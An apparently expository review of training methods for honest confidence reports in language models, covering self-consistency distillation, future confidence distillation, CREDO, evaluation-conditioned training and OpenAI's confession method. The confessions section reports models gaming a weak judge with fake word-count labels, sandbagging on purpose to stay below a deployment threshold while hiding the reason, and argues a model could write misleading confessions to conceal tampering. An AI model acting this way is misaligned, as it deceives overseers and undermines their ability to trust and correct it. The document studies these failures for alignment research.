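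A convincing test would therefore use questions on which the truth, popular opinion and the model's usual answer all differ. It could also train a model to believe false claims about film directors, as described earlier. A probe for belief should give those claims a high probability, while a probe for truth should give them a low one. Even a probe that passed might stop working if developers rewarded the model for the probe's output, because training would favour any change in the activations that improved that output, whether or not the belief had changed.

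## Which training methods aim at the belief itself?

A scoring reward compares a model's report with what happened. To aim at the belief, training would have to compare the report with some sign of what the model believes, such as how often it repeats an answer. Several recent methods change the training target or how the model states its confidence, but most still depend on the correct answers.

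### Ten samples and an answer key

If a model gives the same answer every time, we might take it to be sure of that answer. Researchers could sample several answers, measure how often they agree, and train the model to state that number as its confidence. Cacioli (2026) tried something close to this with Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned model, in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*.

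For each of 2,000 trivia questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model and counted how many were right. The count set a target confidence, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then used supervised fine-tuning, with the ordinary loss for predicting tokens, to train the model to write its most common answer followed by the target confidence.

Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't practise giving wrong answers. But nearly all of these had high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. On new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. It stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time. Under the registered rules, the project should stop after this result.

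Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control run with the targets shuffled between questions, it was 0.501, so the improvement didn't come from practising the format. The result comes from one run of one small model, whose accuracy still fell to 49.7%.

The rescued model also stated either 5% or 95% in nearly all of its reports. It was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%. In 85% of the training questions, the ten samples had been either all right or all wrong, so the model rarely saw an intermediate target. CalibSFT avoided a similar imbalance by using equal numbers of examples for each target.

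Cacioli's target is based on how many samples are correct, so it also doesn't measure agreement. If the model names the same wrong director in all ten samples, a target based on agreement would be close to 100%, but Cacioli's is 5% because every sample is wrong. The model therefore learns to predict its own accuracy, as it would under RLCR. The count of right answers had an AUROC of 0.999, but the model couldn't have computed that count from its samples without the answer key.

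Training a model only to make its answers agree with each other would come closer to targeting its belief, and it would work on questions that nobody can check. But a human simulator, which reports what a human would believe, would also give perfectly consistent answers.

### Learning from a later estimate

Models can often judge an answer better once they have written it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering. On maths problems, the average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. For five open models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

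Kale's method tries to make the later information available earlier. First, a probe learns to predict whether an answer is right from the open model's activations after it has answered. Call this probe's estimate t. A second linear predictor, which reads only the activations from before the answer, then learns to output a number ĉ that minimises

(ĉ − t)².

Once trained, the second predictor can estimate confidence without waiting for the model to answer. These are the average AUROCs for the five open models, where the early probe reads the same activations as the new predictor but learns directly from right and wrong answers:

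| Questions | Early probe | New predictor | Late probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the new predictor closed 53% to 72% of the gap between the two probes. Kale's own figures range from 32% to 66%, perhaps because each is an average of percentages calculated separately for each model.

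Before the models answered, the best ordinary probes had an ECE 0.18 lower than the models' stated confidence on factual questions and 0.20 lower on logic, but only 0.01 lower on maths. After they answered, the differences were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.06. The new method doesn't close this gap, because it trains a separate predictor and leaves the model's reports unchanged.

The predictor is also still being trained for accuracy. Suppose that, on one kind of question, the late probe gives 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half, and is calibrated both times. The early predictor minimizes squared loss by giving the average, 0.6. Since 60% of the answers are right, training it on the outcomes with the Brier score would also give 0.6. The two methods agree whenever the late probe is accurate and keeps all the relevant information that was available earlier.

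The late probe's estimates are less noisy than the outcomes, so a predictor trained on them needs less training data. In the example, their variance is 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the right/wrong labels. Kale finds that the new predictor beats the early probe even when both have only 25 training examples. However, the late probe that supplied the new predictor's targets had learned from the full training set, so the method needs many more labels than this comparison suggests.

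Predictors trained on some factual datasets worked fairly well on another, but they did much worse when the subject changed, such as from factual questions to maths. A predictor that had learned a general signal of confidence should have transferred better.

### Replacing the written number with a readout

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* argues that sampling a confidence as text has two costs. One is random variation. If a model's reports in a given context have average q̄ and variance v, and the target is t, then the expected squared loss is

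(q̄ − t)² + v.

A model that writes 0.5 and 0.9 equally often loses 0.04 more than one that always writes 0.7. A model can avoid this loss by always writing the same number in the same context, but in practice its reports also cluster at a few values across different questions.

The other drawback is that the model can learn only from the numbers it happens to write during training. *ConfTuner* avoids this drawback, but its loss still includes the variance.

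The proposed method, CREDO, avoids both costs by not sampling the confidence. The researchers add two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of possible mistakes, the program reads the probabilities of the two tokens and computes

c = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)].

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence c is 0.75. c can take any value between 0 and 1, and the program trains it directly by gradient descent on (c − t)². The target t is the average of this answer's result (1 or 0) and the success rate of the eight answers sampled for the same question.

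DCPO uses a target of the same form, but CREDO's squared error avoids the bias that comes from DCPO's absolute error. The target still introduces an error of its own when the model can tell its answers apart. In groups of eight, the best readout is

0.5625 × (the chance that this answer is right) + 0.4375 × (the success rate on the question).

If this answer has a 90% chance of being right and the success rate is 60%, the best readout is about 0.77. The researchers accept this error to get less noisy targets.

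They trained Qwen3-8B separately on maths and code, then tested each version on several sets of problems in its own subject:

| Method | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Code accuracy | Code ECE | Code AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 68% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 58% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 75% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

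Some of the accuracy gain comes from a separate part of the method, which gives more training weight to answers whose results differ most from the readout. Without it, accuracy in one run fell from 75% to 72% on maths and from 61% to 57% on code.

The study also shows that the number a model writes can leave out information contained in its output probabilities. For a model trained only for correctness, the researchers replaced the sampled number with an average of all the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. The model's AUROC on maths rose from 0.775 to 0.864 without further training, although its ECE hardly changed.

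Even so, the trained readout is closer to a built-in probe than to a direct view of the model's belief. When the researchers tried a separate small predictor on a model trained only for correctness, the predictor reached an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902 on maths, compared with 0.094 and 0.933 for CREDO in the same run. Both learn from whether the answers were correct, so both should give low confidence to a false claim that the model firmly believes. The readout also doesn't control what the model writes elsewhere, so the model could still express certainty to the user when the readout is 0.6.

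### Describing a better evaluator

The methods described so far need answers that somebody can check, whereas evaluation-conditioned training is meant for cases where the available feedback is flawed. Each training prompt describes the evaluator whose feedback the model will receive. When the model is in use, the developer describes a better evaluator than any used in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to elicit latent knowledge, because the model may know what an ideal evaluator would reward even if no such evaluator exists.

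In the vault example, some training prompts might describe an evaluator who sees only the camera footage, and others might describe one who can also weigh the diamond's pedestal. The developer would later ask the model to report to an evaluator who knows exactly where the diamond is. If the method worked, the model's report in the case of hidden tampering would fall from 0.9 to 0.05.

Harris and colleagues change only the prompts used in training and keep the usual loss or reward. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on articles written from four political viewpoints, naming the viewpoint in each prompt. They then asked for articles with the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. They haven't tested the method on confidence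 reports.

The original model scored 82.0% with the same request, so the labels reduced the damage from the biased articles but did not eliminate it. A Claude model graded the results, and a closely related one had written the training articles, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 7B. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to judge whether it was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned s points, with s between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all.

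The model then accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.4% before training. But the nine runs differed greatly. In six, the model learned to respond to the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user.

Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it. Training therefore already rewarded the desired behaviour in many cases, and the new label reinforced it. In the vault, no evaluator could detect the hidden tampering during training, so the model might instead learn to report what viewers of the footage would expect someone with perfect knowledge to say.

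### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to write a second report, called a confession, about its answer. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can report it without losing the reward it gained.

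Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is likely to be the easiest way to earn the confession reward, even if the reward model judging the confession isn't given the truth in advance. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the trick. Now suppose that denying the trick in the confession would also fool the judge half the time. Admitting it earns more as long as the judge accepts the admission more than half the time. That threshold should usually be easy to meet, because the model can point to the trick and the judge only has to check that one claim.

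OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over the tests, the chance that the model failed to comply and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This understates the share of failures that went unreported, because it also counts cases where the model complied. If the model had failed in 40% of cases, for example, it would have left 11% of its failures unreported.

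Another experiment used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge got worse at detecting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence that training can produce truthful reports even when the model can fool the judge.

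OpenAI attributes most of the remaining misses to genuine confusion, caused, for example, by unclear instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. If that is right, the model was wrong but honest in those cases.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After training, the model was generally more likely to say that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), in which the prompt included a warning that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. The trained model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. These were mostly borderline cases, but they suggest it may be easier to train a model to report its conduct than its reasons.

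Confessions might also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A reader who replied to Barak and colleagues objects that if an AI does something wrong that people would struggle to notice, it might write its confession as a human simulator would. Checking the confession's claim that nothing serious went wrong would then be as hard as checking the original work.

The same comparison of probabilities shows why. Suppose the judge would accept a clean report 99% of the time, because the tampering is so well hidden, but would understand and accept a complicated admission only 90% of the time. The clean report now earns more reward on average. Another reader suggests that pretrained models may already tend to report honestly, and that training could strengthen this tendency even if some of the feedback is wrong. A third replies that this works better when the errors in the feedback are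 random than when they are consistently biased towards what people would say.

The method would be harder to apply to confidence than to cheating, because cheating usually leaves evidence in the transcript that a judge can check. If a model writes 0.9 but believes 0.6, there may be no such evidence, and a judge who rewards plausible explanations could reward a good defence of either number.

### What each method would do with a false belief

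Suppose a model is certain that the wrong person directed a film. It gives that name in every sample and would bet on it. An honest report would be close to 1, but training would aim for something else:

| Method | What training fits the report to | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Cacioli's fine-tuning | right answers among ten samples | 5% |
| Future confidence distillation | a late probe's estimate of accuracy | low, if the probe can detect the error |
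| CREDO | this answer's result and the success rate | 0 |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | what the described evaluator would reward | low, if that evaluator knows the film |
| Confessions | the judge's view of the report | depends on what the judge knows and accepts |

Developers could train the report to match a measure of belief that doesn't use the answer key, such as agreement between samples or the probability at which the model's decisions switch. Both would be close to 1 in this case. But training would fit the report to the measure even where the measure differs from the belief. For example, sampling at a high temperature would lower agreement, and the model would learn to report less confidence than it has.

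Training could also change the measure, because a model rewarded for matching its own agreement rate could learn to give less varied answers and always report 1. Developers can prevent this by fixing the targets before training, but those targets describe the original model, and the model's beliefs may change as it trains.
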